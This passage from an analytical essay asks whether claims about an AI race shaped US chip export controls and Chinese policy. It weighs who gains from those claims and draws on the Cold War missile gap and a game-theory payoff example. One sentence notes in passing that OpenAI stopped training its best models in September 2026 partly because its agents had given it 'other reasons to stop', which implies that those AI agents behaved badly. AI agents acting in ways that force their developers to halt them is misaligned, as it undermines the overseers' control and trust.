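- **Cost.** A government that gives up money, votes or good relations with allies for the sake of an argument probably believes it.

The timing of the October 2022 chip controls fits fairly well with the view that the arguments influenced policy. The Schmidt commission had recommended tighter controls in 2021, and Jake Sullivan had announced the goal of as large a lead as possible three weeks before the controls. Some of the people involved in the arguments also worked on the policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing a report by WIRED, traces the key work to a group who had overlapped at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the White House science office. The group included Jason Matheny, who had worked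 at Bostrom's institute, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who became White House advisers.

But the first Trump administration had already moved in this direction for more ordinary reasons. In 2019 it restricted American sales to Huawei and pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. Transformer says that concern about AGI partly drove the 2022 controls, but it also says that this concern grew among key officials after the release of ChatGPT, which came nearly eight weeks after the controls.

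The officials' accounts come late. In January 2025, as Biden's team was leaving office, Axios reporters summarized what its senior members had said in several private conversations. Whatever they told the public about jobs and misinformation, they had calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch", according to the passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes. The reporters' summary doesn't show what anyone believed in 2022, and the government hasn't published the internal papers that might.

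The export controls put American technology companies' sales at risk, which is the best evidence that the administration wasn't only trying to please them. Nvidia had warned investors in August 2022 that new licence requirements might cost it $400 million in sales in a single quarter. The administration also acted before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to similar limits, so American makers of chipmaking equipment risked losing customers to foreign competitors. The controls also risked retaliation from China, which in 2023 restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics.

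The control claim therefore probably drove the 2022 measure, in the moderate form that a lead in AI brings military and economic power. There is much less evidence that officials were thinking of a decisive strategic advantage. Fear of better Chinese weapons would have been reason enough for the measure.

Trump's decision to allow chip sales to China is hard to explain if the claim determines policy. He reversed the ban on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, the same month the White House published *Winning the Race*. If advanced AI is near and whoever gets it first will rule, selling chips to the main rival is a serious mistake.

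Some of Trump's officials had rejected the idea that AGI was imminent. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called it "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks said that winning meant the world would run on "the American technology stack, rather than China's". Anyone who defines winning this way can support the sales and still sincerely want America to win.

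Unlike the 2022 policy, however, these decisions offered financial gains. The H20 decision helped a company whose chief executive had just lobbied the president in person, and the later H200 sales promised the Treasury a 25% cut. Transformer also notes that Nvidia gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund and that his main AI advisers came from a small circle of investors and technology companies. The donation and the advisers' backgrounds don't prove that anyone changed a policy for money. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also gave $1 million each, and presidents choose advisers partly because they already agree with them.

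The administration still held back Nvidia's newest chips, so the claim that whoever controls AI controls the future kept some influence. But Biden's officials had refused the kind of sales this administration allowed, and had done so to protect the same American lead, so knowing that an official wants America to win doesn't help much in predicting what the official will do.

### Who gains from the claims?

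In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, calls executives' warnings "politics masked as predictions". He argues that a company that says it is building something that could end the world makes itself indispensable to any government that wants to prevent this. In his view, the prospect of superintelligence also justifies enormous valuations for companies that don't yet make steady profits, and fear of a less careful rival makes moving fast look like the safe choice. He says warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm controls get less attention because their problems seem small beside extinction.

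The companies' behaviour gives a good deal of support to the view that the arguments justified choices already made. According to an article in Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Zuckerberg warned senators, who were questioning him about a privacy scandal, that strict rules could make America fall behind Chinese companies. OpenAI's advice to the government on its 2025 AI plan mentions China more than 30 times and gives competition with it as a reason for every proposal, including looser copyright rules. Transformer's main funder, as the article's author disclosed, is Coefficient Giving, which the article also names among the groups that shaped Biden's policy,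 so she had some incentive to be less critical of that side.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studied a series of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses linked light regulation with American values, and several senators then made the same link. That order is consistent with companies having supplied the argument. But witnesses always speak early in a hearing, and senators had already been worrying about China for years, independently of the companies.

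The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist who now criticises the outlook, is less inclined to attribute the claims to cynicism. In a 2024 paper, Torres and Timnit Gebru trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of related ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, whose followers hope that AI will help to bring about a utopia. On this view, many executives and many of the people who warn about extinction believe what they say, want much the same future, and disagree mainly about how carefully to approach it. This describes some of OpenAI's founders quite well, but not Anthony Aguirre, who wants nobody to build AGI, or the many signatories of the 2023 letters who have no interest in utopia.

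Some of the critics' factual claims are also too strong. O'Sullivan writes that Biden's executive order required companies to demonstrate that their models stayed within specified safety limits, but it only required them to report their test results. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction caused the investment boom. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investors, and the speed of development then made people worry about extinction. The news coverage that Ryazanov and colleagues studied fits this order. *Examining Popular Arguments* also points out that OpenAI used agreements that restricted what its former employees could say, which it would have had less reason to do if it profited from frightening stories about its products.

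The usual reply to the charge of self-interest is that many people who make these claims have asked for limits on themselves, but some of those limits would burden them very little. When Altman proposed licences for the most capable models in 2023, OpenAI could easily have afforded one, while a smaller competitor might not have. The chip controls that Amodei supports mainly hurt Nvidia and Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Hinton is a more convincing example, because he left his job at Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to stop training its best models was also expensive, although by then its agents had given it other reasons to stop.

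AI companies clearly use both claims to get what they want. That is a reason to check the claims more carefully when executives make them, but it doesn't show that the claims are false. Vaccine makers have a financial reason to say that vaccines work, and they are right, though tobacco companies also had a financial reason to deny that smoking causes cancer, and they were wrong. Companies can also lose control of how an argument is used, as the export controls showed.

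### The missile gap

A claim about a race can lead to much more spending even if it is wrong. Soon after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the Gaither committee, appointed by President Eisenhower, recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years. Eisenhower had seen photographs from U-2 spy planes and doubted the danger, but he still asked Congress for roughly $1.3 billion more in January 1958. That August, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have about 10 intercontinental missiles in 1959, 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Senator John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

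Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, reviewed the evidence when he took office and told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour. The White House disowned the remark, and the following month Kennedy asked Congress for money to speed up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programmes. By September the intelligence agencies, using satellite photographs, had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number was probably four, and the United States already had dozens.

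The timing suggests that the claim of a missile gap influenced spending in 1958, when even Eisenhower, who doubted it, agreed to spend a little more. By March 1961 the claim looks more like a justification. Kennedy's defense secretary no longer believed in the gap, but Kennedy had promised to close it, and the Air Force wanted even more missiles than he was ready to buy. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

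Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged Americans to overestimate Soviet missile strength by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which would operate many of the new American missiles, produced some of the highest estimates. Politicians who repeated these estimates could have sincerely believed them.

Today's claims are easier to check in one respect, because anyone can test a published Chinese model, whereas hardly anyone in 1958 could see the U-2 photographs. American leaders also now say they are ahead rather than behind. But Kennedy's audience most needed to know what the Soviet Union intended to build, and the hardest part of the question today is still what China intends to build.

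### Can talk of a race start one?

A missile gap did develop, but with the United States ahead of the Soviet Union. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to narrow it, and this brought the two superpowers closer to nuclear war than they had ever been.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh raised a similar worry in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which they wrote in November 2017, less than three months after Putin's lesson. They accepted that the rhetoric reflected some real competition, such as companies' fight over a small number of talented researchers. But they treated the story of a race as dangerous in itself, apart from the danger that developers in an actual race might neglect safety to get ahead.

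The trust dilemma can show how much talk it would take to change a government's choice. Take the payoffs used earlier for a 15% risk of catastrophe when one country races and 25% when both do. Let x be the probability one government assigns to its rival racing. Holding back is worth 6(1 − x) − 3x, or 6 − 9x. Racing is worth 5.5(1 − x) − 1.25x, or 5.5 − 6.75x. Racing becomes the better choice once x is above about 22%. A government that started at 10% could therefore decide to race after hearing a few alarming speeches, even if it still thought its rival was probably holding back. The rival would see this and have a much better reason to race too. The payoffs are invented, but in any dilemma of this kind a government can reasonably start racing before it is sure that anyone else is.

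There is some evidence of this effect in China, most of it anecdotal. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published *Winning the Race*. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told her group that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

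Chinese policy has changed less than the theory might lead us to expect. After nearly nine years of American talk about a race, China's five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and its AI Plus programme doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. China has put far more effort into making its own chips. It wanted to do so before 2017, but American export controls made it urgent. Beijing seems to have reacted more strongly to those controls than to the talk of a race, although the same argument lay behind both.
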